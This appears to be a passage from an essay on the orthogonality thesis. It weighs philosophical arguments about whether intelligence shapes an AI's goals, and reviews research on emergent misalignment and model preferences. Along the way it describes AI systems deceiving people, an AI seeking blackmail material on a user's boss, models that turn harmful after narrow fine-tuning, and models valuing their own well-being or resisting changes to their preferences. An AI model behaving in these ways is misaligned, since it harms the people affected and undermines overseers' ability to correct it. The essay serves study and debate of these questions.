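Häggström agrees that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do whatever humans can do. He also agrees that it would act on any goal it adopted, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. How often it would reflect on its final goal is an open question, and he thinks this may depend on its design.

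He expects it to revise that goal very rarely, because a paperclip maximiser would judge any change of goal by how many paperclips the change would produce. The same reasoning explains reflective stability.

The same reasoning can occasionally justify changing a goal. Häggström imagines that the paperclip maximiser is captured by a more powerful AI that aims to preserve ecosystems and can read the maximiser's source code. The captor orders the maximiser to adopt its own goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. Häggström adds that an agent might refuse if it followed functional decision theory, which is controversial and was developed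 partly to make agents resistant to blackmail.

In this example the maximiser reflects on its final goal and changes it, yet every step of its reasoning is about how to get more paperclips. Häggström can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental. If he is right, "intelligence" can have the same meaning in both premises of the argument for AI risk.

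He also thinks the complaint about which thoughts a Go program could have is ambiguous. A thought might be accessible to a system in that the system can consider whether it is true, or in that it can conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider any thought that a human can. But greater intelligence makes some conclusions less accessible, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then "keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal" is false, and an intelligent Go player will not believe it.

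This answer gives "better" a meaning that Müller and Cannon did not intend. A system that understood English would know that people do not use the word to mean "leads to more wins at Go". Häggström admits that "better" might have an objective meaning, and that his reply would fail if his three conditions for moral convergence were met. But a defender of the thesis can accept that the Go player could reach moral conclusions. One commenter on the forum post, a moral realist, grants that it probably could and asks why this would make it behave differently.

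Müller and Cannon consider whether relativism could rescue the argument. If no goal is better than any other, then nobody can really reflect on goals, and the thesis holds even for general intelligence. They object that people who warn about extinction could then call it bad only by their own ethics, and couldn't even discuss the matter with anyone who disagrees. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is very sceptical of moral realism and still discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

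Häggström suggests that humans change their goals so often because they do not know clearly what their final goals are, if they have any, and try out different ones until something suits them. On this view, human flexibility is a sign of confusion rather than superior intelligence. The closest human equivalent to a paperclip maximiser may be a drug addict who robs his mother to buy his next dose. But Häggström's explanation raises a difficulty for the thesis's defenders, because an AI might not have a clear final goal either.

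### Goals that a system has to work out

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that most final goals are too complicated to program in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples count, or paperclips in a computer simulation, or ones too small to hold paper. It also doesn't settle whether something is still a paperclip if nobody is left to use it. A maximiser that counted only usable paperclips would be much less dangerous.

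If programmers can't answer all these questions beforehand, the system has to learn what its goal is. But learning seems to require a standard of correctness. If the system corrects its goal by some standard, meeting that standard was already its final goal. If it has no standard, any change to its goal is arbitrary, so it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

Petersen responds that people often reason about ends by making vague ones more specific. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money, someone could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it. But happiness is so vague a goal that working out what it consists of is hardly different from choosing a new one. Petersen suggests that such reasoning aims at coherence, a fit among all of someone's beliefs and desires in which none is beyond revision. He thinks coherence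 can guide the choice of a goal without being a goal itself.

Bostrom's book describes a method that Petersen treats as a kind of coherence reasoning. The system considers many possible utility functions and estimates how likely each is to be the right one. It values an outcome o at

V(o) = Σ P(U is right | o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible utility functions U. Designers would also have to supply a criterion for which utility function is right, and Petersen acknowledges that nobody knows how to specify one in detail.

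Petersen then argues that a coherent agent must take other people's goals into account. It has to plan with its future selves, as the future-Tuesday example suggests. Software can copy and divide itself, so there may be no sharp line between an agent's future self and a descendant. Bostrom suggests that such agents may be best identified by "teleological threads", chains of systems connected by a shared goal. Petersen extends these threads backwards. A paperclip maximiser's human designers are its predecessors, so their intentions are at least relevant to what its goal is. It would see that they wanted usable paperclips. If one designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her old boss at an office supply shop, it would see that she too had predecessors and that no sharp line divides her goals from other people's. It would end up looking for a coherent set of goals that included everyone's,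 and Petersen says that this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

Coherence on its own does not lead this far. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. The formula above can also produce bad results without any inconsistency. Suppose a system is 90 per cent confident that only usable paperclips count, and gives a 10 per cent chance to the view that anything shaped like a paperclip does. One plan makes a million usable paperclips and leaves people alone. Another turns everyone into a trillion microscopic ones that nobody can use. If both utility functions simply count what they treat as paperclips, the values are

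0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000

and

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 100,000,000,000.

The system would choose to kill everyone, even though it thought its goal probably didn't require this. Its designers might prevent this by capping how much any one interpretation of the goal can contribute, but the system could be coherent without a cap.

The inference from successors to predecessors is also weak. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to give its successors its own goal, because they will then make more paperclips, but it gains no paperclips by adopting its predecessors' goals. People who learn that sexual desire evolved because it led to children do not usually conclude that they should stop using contraception. Petersen can answer that people already know what they want, whereas the system is still finding out. But its designers' intentions will settle what it wants only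 if its criterion for the right utility function refers to those intentions, in which case it respects them because its designers gave it a suitable criterion.

Petersen accepts that some goals could be simple enough that a system would not have to learn them. Programmers might specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size so precisely that the system had nothing left to work out, and he says we would then "still be in serious trouble". He estimates about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent systems will automatically be ethical.

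### Whether moral skill brings moral goals

As Dung describes it, the philosopher Peter Railton's hypothesis is that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to moral considerations depend on each other. Part of the evidence is that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. If Railton is right, engineers could not easily remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve other problems. He does not claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible, so his view is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but it suggests that superintelligent systems would be moral by default.

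Dung answers Railton, as well as Müller and Cannon, with his distinction between moral skill and final goals. A superintelligence might be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it. He thinks undermining the thesis would require showing that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

This is a good reply if Railton is talking only about skill. If responding properly to moral considerations includes acting on them, then Railton is proposing the kind of dependence that Dung asks for. The evidence from psychopaths would still be limited, because it concerns human brains, and a machine that learned differently might not have the same deficits.

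Dung gives two explanations of why humans might revise their final goals when an AI would not. One is that human final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. Even hunger strikers still feel hungry, and they refuse food for the sake of something else they care about. The other is that a process separate from an AI's reasoning may fix its goals, even if this is not true of humans.

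Dung's example of such a process is reinforcement learning, in which an external reward function scores what the system does. Training can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward, including a meaningless one. Some systems trained on video games have circled indefinitely because doing so earned points. But a system that rarely receives a reward has little to learn from. Dung leaves open whether training on any reward function could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would have, and whether his argument applies to systems trained in other ways. If only some reward functions could produce such abilities, this would restrict the goals of trained systems, but not necessarily to moral ones.

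### A pretty large angle

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson says he thinks that intelligence and good goals tend to go together. He rejects what he calls the practically relevant version of the orthogonality thesis and accepts at most a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". The angle has an exact counterpart in statistics, where the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between them. Aaronson does not give a number, but an angle of 90 degrees would mean no correlation, and 80 degrees would mean a correlation of about 0.17.

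He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 have mastered philosophy and science and now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals so completely. On the usual account, a paperclip maximiser would learn more moral philosophy than any human in order to deceive people, but would never use it to question its own directive. He acknowledges that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

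Aaronson also describes the Second World War as a huge test of the thesis. He says the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer people. But many of the scientists he lists were Jewish, and they had good reason to oppose the Nazis regardless of how intelligence affects people's goals. He anticipates the objection that human examples may not apply to AI, and replies that future systems may not pursue a single goal. ChatGPT's goal could be helping users, predicting the next piece of text, both or neither. He thinks a system that had the pursuit of wisdom among its goals would not kill people for the iron in their bodies.

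A commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* thinks Aaronson has mistaken the thesis for a stronger claim. Aaronson accepts the literal thesis, since he agrees that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but he disagrees with the assumption that one would be easy to make by accident.

Yudkowsky had already responded to philosophers who define intelligence to include having reasonable goals. On Arbital, he imagines an agent powerful enough to build Dyson spheres, structures that would capture most of a star's energy. Refusing to call this agent intelligent would not change what it does or can do. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on a definition, and it shows why the charge of equivocation is little reassurance. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause great damage.

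It does not answer Aaronson, who is making a prediction, not proposing a definition. Yudkowsky treats predictions separately, and lists one as a way to reject orthogonality: the view that a paperclip maximiser must have some defect that makes it less capable. If that were true, the agent would be worse at building Dyson spheres, whether or not anyone called it intelligent.

### Disputes about words and disputes about behaviour

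Another commenter on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* imagines a device that looks like a calculator and shows 7 when someone types 2 + 2. People could say that it is broken, that arithmetic is subjective, or that it is not doing addition. Likewise, they could say that a robot doing something immoral is broken, that morality is subjective, or that the robot is not thinking about morality. The commenter considers these different descriptions of the same thing. Someone replies that further investigation can rule some of them out.

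Testing more sums would help show what the calculator is doing. If it shows 9 for 3 + 3 and 11 for 4 + 4, it is probably adding the numbers and then adding 3. If its answers follow no pattern, it is probably broken. Similarly, if a robot's harmful acts reliably lead to more paperclips, people can predict what it will do next without first agreeing on whether it is intelligent.

Several disagreements about reflection disappear under this test. If a system makes paperclips for a year and then switches to protecting ecosystems, Häggström would say that paperclips were never its final goal, and others would say that its final goal changed, but both descriptions fit the same behaviour. Petersen's system also behaves the same whether we say that it learned its final goal or that it found means to a vaguer one.

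Other disagreements are about predictions. If Railton is right, removing a system's concern for others should make it worse at solving unrelated problems. If Aaronson is right, a capable system with a senseless goal should be harder to build than one with a sensible goal. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with both predictions, because a system that is hard to build can still exist.

The thesis would be harder to defend if every system capable of escaping human control would reconsider its final goal and replace it with a better one. Müller and Cannon argue that such a system would be able to reflect on its goals, but not that reflection would improve them. A commenter on the forum post imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent but never change sides, because history, not logic, determined which country each of them loves. In reply to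 a similar objection, Müller and Cannon said they assume that the results of reflection would not be random. But even if the results are not random, a system could arrive at a goal that is worse for humans than its original one.

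## Which goals the systems people build are likely to have

According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, but it doesn't follow that anyone is likely to build one. Similarly, proving that there is an even prime, 2, doesn't establish how likely someone is to pick it, because that depends on how they choose. Someone who picks at random from the 168 primes below 1,000 has only a 1 in 168 chance of picking 2, while someone who always picks the smallest prime is certain to pick it.

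Developers choose the training data and methods, test the results, and usually want a system that doesn't harm people. They aren't picking minds at random from the whole of mind design space, so even if only a tiny part of that space has goals compatible with human survival, it doesn't follow that an AI will almost certainly be dangerous. But their good intentions don't guarantee that it will be safe.

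Arbital lists three claims about the methods people could actually use:

- Implementation dependence: these methods are varied enough to produce both AIs with the values people want and AIs without them.
- Value loadability: at least one of these methods lets designers choose an advanced AI's goal freely.
- Pragmatic inevitability: there is some goal that almost all of these methods lead to, whatever the designers intended.

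The orthogonality thesis doesn't determine which goals the systems people build are likely to have. If every method available to humans produced AIs that cared only about their own survival, a paperclip maximiser would still be a possible mind, but nobody could make one.

Bostrom expected a simple goal, such as maximising paperclips, to be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. This is plausible if programmers have to write the goal down, but less so for language models, which learn from human writing. Getting such a model to talk like a considerate person is probably easier than making it care only about paperclips.

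### How much a costly goal matters

Christiano doubted that agents could pursue every goal with equal efficiency. In comments on Arbital, he suggested that some useful algorithms may work best with goals about an agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal. Redirecting them towards something in the outside world might use up a constant fraction of the agent's resources. The article also reports that he gives significant probability to a more serious failure, in which powerful agents with limited computing power could keep only some goals stable, and these might not include human-friendly ones.

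In his model of two competing projects, a 5 per cent handicap still leaves a 48 per cent chance of being ahead. If the logarithms of the projects' productivities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ln 2 (a factor of two), the handicapped project is ahead with probability

Φ(ln 0.95 / (√2 × ln 2)) = Φ(−0.052) ≈ 0.48,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The √2 is there because both projects vary. Christiano called a loss of this size "regrettable but far from catastrophic".

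He also pointed out that the handicap matters more if there are more competitors or if luck averages out over time. With ten otherwise evenly matched projects, a 5 per cent handicap lowers one project's chance of winning from 10 per cent to about 8.9 per cent. That is a loss of about a ninth of its chance, compared with about a twenty-fourth when there are only two projects. If two projects have separate luck in each period, and the one with the higher average log productivity wins, the handicapped project's chance falls to about 30 per cent over 100 periods and about 5 per cent over 1,000.

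A small loss of effectiveness has little effect on which goals prevail in a short competition but could decide a long one. The loss may also be much larger than people think. Christiano worried that someone could easily make a sloppy argument that one approach to AI is 10 per cent as effective as another when it is really 0.0001 per cent as effective.

### Values that change with understanding

Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis (2024) is a middle position between orthogonality and convergence. She argues that an agent's values change as it learns and thinks more, but that different agents need not end up with the same values. In her view, agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed.

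One of her arguments uses money pumps. Maximising expected utility in a complex world takes too much computation for an agent of modest intelligence. A highly intelligent agent has reason to come close to doing so, since others could otherwise use money pumps to exploit it. The form of an agent's preferences therefore depends partly on its intelligence. But this doesn't favour humane goals over paperclips, because a count of paperclips can also serve as a utility function.

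Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. Suppose an agent thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely. Selling umbrellas is worth 10 to it if it rains and nothing otherwise, and selling ice cream is worth 6 if it is sunny and nothing otherwise. The expected scores are 5 and 3, so it sells umbrellas. Another agent thinks the probability of rain is 2/3, but cares half as much about anything that happens in the rain. Its scores are

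2/3 × 5 = 3.33 and 1/3 × 6 = 2.

The ratio is again 5 to 3, so the agent makes the same choice. More generally, if we double the weight an agent gives to some possible worlds and halve the value of everything in them, the ranking of its options stays the same.

An observer therefore can't always tell from an agent's choices whether it has unusual beliefs or unusual values. Taylor infers that if intelligence constrains beliefs, it probably constrains values too, though she considers this one of her weaker arguments. But we can still tell the two agents apart by comparing their beliefs with the weather. If it rains on half of all days, the agent that expects rain half the time has the more accurate beliefs, and a designer could aim for accurate beliefs whatever the agent's goal.

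Taylor's main model of an agent with limited computing power is logical induction, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements. Many programs bet on the statements, a theorem prover settles the bets when it finds a proof, and the market prices serve as probabilities. Some statements are never proved or refuted, such as the axiom of choice if the algorithm starts from the other axioms of set theory. Nothing forces the probability of such a statement towards a particular value, but it changes over time to fit better with the probabilities of other statements. Taylor thinks values may similarly change with reflection without all converging.

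Taylor also argues from changes in an agent's picture of the world, like those that de Blanc studied. Paperclips are a natural thing for a mind of roughly human intelligence to care about, but may be much less natural for one that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. Aaronson imagined a fairly large angle between intelligence and goals, but Taylor guesses it is about 3 degrees, though she says she doesn't know exactly what this number would measure.

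Her most practical example is the computer game Minecraft. Developers who reward a program only for beating the game usually fail to train it to win. A program rewarded for exploring and collecting resources is much more likely to win, even without a reward for winning. In systems that learn from rewards, some goals therefore lead to much more competence than others. Some other design might learn equally well with any goal, so this doesn't refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. But it gives people who train systems by reward a reason to choose goals like exploring and acquiring things.

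### Selection for intelligence

The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further than Taylor. It accepts "logical orthogonality", the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is a possible mind, but rejects "empirical orthogonality", the claim that realistic training, competition and self-modification could plausibly produce arbitrary, simple goals. Following the philosopher Nick Land, it predicts that successful agents will increasingly value intelligence itself, but not that they will be kind to humans.

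The argument is that keeping a goal like making paperclips puts an agent at a disadvantage. The agent has to work out what counts as a paperclip each time its understanding of physics changes. It also has to turn down changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and compete with rivals that pursue power and intelligence directly. If the agent loses 1 per cent of its resources this way in each round of competition, after 100 rounds it would have 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of what an otherwise identical rival had, and after 1,000 rounds about 0.004 per cent.

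However, this disadvantage might not continue at the same rate. A patient paperclip maximiser could put off making paperclips and spend everything on research and growth, like its rivals. Its only handicap would be the effort of remembering and protecting its goal, which might take a tiny share of a large agent's resources. According to the essay, such an agent could value intelligence as a means, but its goal would be unlikely to survive repeated reflection and changes in its understanding. Its rivals would have a similar problem, because they would have to decide what counts as more intelligence as their theories changed. One commenter pointed out that there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent, just as there are many ways to fill a universe with diamonds.

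The essay also appeals to human history. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and they now map radiation left over from the early universe. This is some evidence that goals broaden as intelligence grows, but weaker evidence that they turn into a desire for intelligence itself, since many highly intelligent people care more about their families or music.

Selection might not favour intelligence. Another commenter gives the example of ants, which are very successful because they are well adapted to their surroundings. Small AI agents that copied themselves quickly, using few resources, could similarly outcompete a few clever ones. The author replies that ants are not competing with humans to control the future, and that humans could easily change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

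Another objection is that one agent might take control before selection had time to work, and then keep its original goal because it had no rivals. The author considers this the strongest objection, and replies that staying in control would take a great deal of intelligence. But a paperclip maximiser could value intelligence as a way to stay in control and still use its remaining resources to make paperclips.

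Some readers thought the essay had missed what the orthogonality thesis says. One commenter agreed that competition makes some goals more likely than others, but thought this was obvious, and irrelevant because even the strong form of the thesis concerns only what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. The commenter was less sure about the goal of filling the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. This goal is easy to state but requires a false belief, which might make the agent worse at planning. Arbital's version of the thesis excludes goals that, like this one, also specify how the agent must think.

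The readers are right about the thesis, but the essay's prediction could still be correct. The prediction would be less plausible if AI systems that could modify themselves protected whatever goals they had inherited, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursued intelligence.

### Selection for usefulness

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen also reasons from selection but expects almost the opposite result. Organisms have to keep themselves alive, and evolution has given them internal checks that reject a bad action before it kills them. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. AI systems don't have to maintain themselves. People keep the ones that are useful, so he expects AI to become submissive and eager to please rather than power-seeking.

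Which forecast is better depends on what people reward. A company that keeps the assistants its customers like will select for pleasing customers, and perhaps for flattering them. A company that keeps the agents that earn the most money on their own may select for acquiring resources. An AI that is useful to one person can also harm others. Heylighen himself describes an AI that looks for material to blackmail a user's boss in order to save the user's job. He thinks developers can prevent such behaviour with safeguards, so selection for usefulness is not enough on its own.

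Heylighen also argues that intelligence requires values. An agent that tried to consider every possible sequence of events would never finish. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, and a 500-word text drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰. An agent must therefore decide what to ignore, a difficulty Heylighen calls the frame problem. He argues that organisms solve it with their values. An animal, for example, notices food and danger and ignores most of the background.

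This is a good argument that an intelligent agent needs some sense of what is relevant, but it doesn't show that this sense has to be moral. A chess program ignores most sequences of moves because it can roughly judge which positions are likely to lead to a win. A paperclip maximiser could similarly learn which situations tend to lead to more paperclips. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts usually work only in a narrow field, and that a rigid goal would make an agent less flexible. He may be right that nobody will find shortcuts for paperclips that work as widely as the ones that people learn from culture, but he does not prove it.

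Language models learn what is relevant from human writing, and Heylighen argues that they learn human values along with it. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will probably choose something like "wrong", because people usually write that. He says there is no chance that a model asked to design a paperclip factory will suggest using human flesh. He therefore thinks the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

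He adds that models seem to have become better at moral reasoning as they have become better at reasoning in general. This improvement doesn't show that intelligence would bring good values by itself, because developers also train models to give answers that people approve of. As Dung argues, skill at resolving moral dilemmas is also different from wanting to do what is right.

Moral behaviour in language models is better evidence about likely goals than about possible ones. It suggests that people can get fairly decent conduct from a capable system by training it on human writing and feedback. This weakens the assumption that a system's goals will be alien unless its designers specify human values in full. It doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis, which implies that kind AIs are possible as well as paperclip maximisers. How reassuring the evidence is depends partly on how easily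 further training can undo the good behaviour.

### Retraining a model on bad examples

Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a small amount of training can greatly change a model's behavior. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the original discovery, which Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. Betley's team took a model that had already had safety training and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a smaller set of examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts, such as "I am bored".

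Other researchers have found the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), it appears in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families. Even a rank-1 adapter can cause it. This is a small adjustment that adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a table of the model's weights. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the adapter requires learning 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The altered models may still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so the effect differs from a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety training.

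Zhang and colleagues investigated why some questions bring out more harmful answers than others. They fine-tuned models on several narrow sets of examples, including insecure code, risky financial advice and answers to chemistry questions posted online. For the chemistry questions, they used either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer. Both sets made the models behave worse in general, but the downvoted answers had a larger effect. Examples that are not deliberately harmful can therefore also weaken a model's safety training.

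They tested the models on three sets of questions: 24 from the earlier research, 320 about harmful behaviour, and 1,414 that ordinary users might ask. Each model answered every question 50 or 100 times, and other language models scored the answers. In most cases, the better a model learned the narrow examples, the more harmful its other answers became. Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules to see if a model could learn to give risky financial advice equally well while becoming less harmful on other questions, but found no clear case of this.

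They also compared the fine-tuned models with the original pre-trained model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. On the two larger sets of questions, the average correlation between a fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores and the pre-trained model's was about 0.3. The correlation was statistically significant for 3 of 5 fine-tuned models on the ordinary questions and 6 of 7 on the questions about harm. It was not significant for any of 16 models on the original 24 questions, but with so few questions a correlation has to be above about 0.5 to pass their test. The pre-trained model therefore seems to have some influence on what a fine-tuned model does, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in scores, so much of the variation must come from elsewhere.

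These experiments are evidence against the view that a language model will stay decent because it learned from human writing. A model can absorb human values and then behave badly after training on a few thousand examples or fewer. The experiments are weaker evidence that intelligence and goals are separate, because researchers would also have to measure how much general ability the model keeps after that training.

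The breadth of the change also suggests that some goals are easier to combine than others. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a model learns to be harmful in general more easily than in only one narrow area. Developers may therefore find it hard to change one part of a model's behaviour without changing the rest. One explanation is that the model has learned from human writing what kinds of people give bad advice, and starts to imitate them in other ways. If so, the connection between bad financial advice and other harmful behaviour comes from the training data, and a mind that had learned from something else might not have it.

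### Whether models come to prefer the same things

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether more capable models have more consistent preferences, and whether those preferences are more similar across models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models, 18 of them open-source, to choose between pairs of outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders.

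To turn these choices into scores, they assumed that a model's utility for each outcome varies around an average. If outcomes x and y have average utilities μₓ and μᵧ and variances σₓ² and σᵧ², the probability that the model prefers x is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted the averages and variances to each model's choices, and the fit was better for larger models than for smaller ones.

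Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. A model that chose at random between every pair would have circular preferences in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1 per cent. When Mazeika and colleagues let models answer in their own words, for instance by asking which painting they would save from a fire, the largest chose the option with the highest score more than 60 per cent of the time. These results fit the earlier arguments that intelligence restricts the form of an agent's preferences, although the researchers mostly studied what models said they preferred, not what they did.

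Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models tended to have more similar preferences. They measured capability with a test of knowledge in many subjects. They compared preferences using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are exactly proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

Some of the preferences make it hard to believe that the models are converging on the moral truth, as a moral realist might hope. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly. More reassuringly, larger models were less favourable to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion.

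Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This fits with reflective stability and counts slightly against the prediction that systems hold their goals less firmly as they become more intelligent. But the models only compared descriptions of possible futures and had no opportunity to rewrite themselves.

### What shared training data hides

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' preferences converge because the models learned from much of the same text. Similarly, if a hundred students read one textbook, the best of them will give the most similar answers, even where it is wrong. Their agreement shows that they learned the book well, not that the book is right or that clever students would have reached the same conclusions without it.

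We should expect larger models trained on shared data to agree more in their values. This would happen if intelligence itself leads minds towards certain values, but also if it only helps models learn the values in their data.

The experiments on emergent misalignment are similarly limited, because they used models that had already learned from human writing. They show that narrow training can change how these models behave more broadly. They don't show that harmful traits go together in every kind of mind, or that a system could become highly intelligent with a goal like making paperclips from the start.

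A better test would train models of different sizes on several collections of text with conflicting values, keeping the factual content as similar as possible. If the largest models converged on values that their texts did not share, this would be evidence that intelligence affects goals. If they only matched the values in their own texts more closely, this would suggest that the data matters more. But the test could reveal little about minds that had learned nothing from humans, because all the texts would be written by people, who inherited the needs and emotions of a social species.
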